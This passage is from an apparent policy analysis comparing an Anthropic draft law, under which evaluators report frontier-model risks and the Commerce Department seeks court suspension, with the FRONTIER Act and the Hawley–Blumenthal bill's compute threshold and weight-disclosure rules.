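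According to CNA, independent evaluators would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other department or official could halt the model's development, deployment or internal use. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would also let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

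The objection about incumbents applies differently here, because the threshold is so high that the draft would put little burden on a newcomer apart from the evaluations. It would do more to protect developers from the government, because it would probably rule out another sudden suspension like the one in June and override some state laws. Anthropic has an obvious interest in both. Even so, requiring a judge's approval is a real limit on an executive that might otherwise use a halt to punish a company it disliked, as Judge Lin found the Pentagon had done with its supply-chain designation.

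The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the executive more power over AI developers while letting Congress control which models that power covers. Developers would have to hand over code and weights on request, and would face a fine of $1 million a day if they deployed a model without complying. The law would at first cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Energy Department could not change that definition without Congress's approval, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Because the department could not update the definition itself, the law would miss a growing number of dangerous models as developers learned to train them with less computing, until Congress acted.

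Anthropic's draft assumes that the developer and the government are separate. If the government took over the developers, the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to stop its own president's model. It probably wouldn't, and no company would be left to sue, as Anthropic did in March. To make this power to go to court useful against a public monopoly, Congress would have to act before the takeover to let someone outside the executive branch bring the case, such as a state attorney general or a congressional committee.
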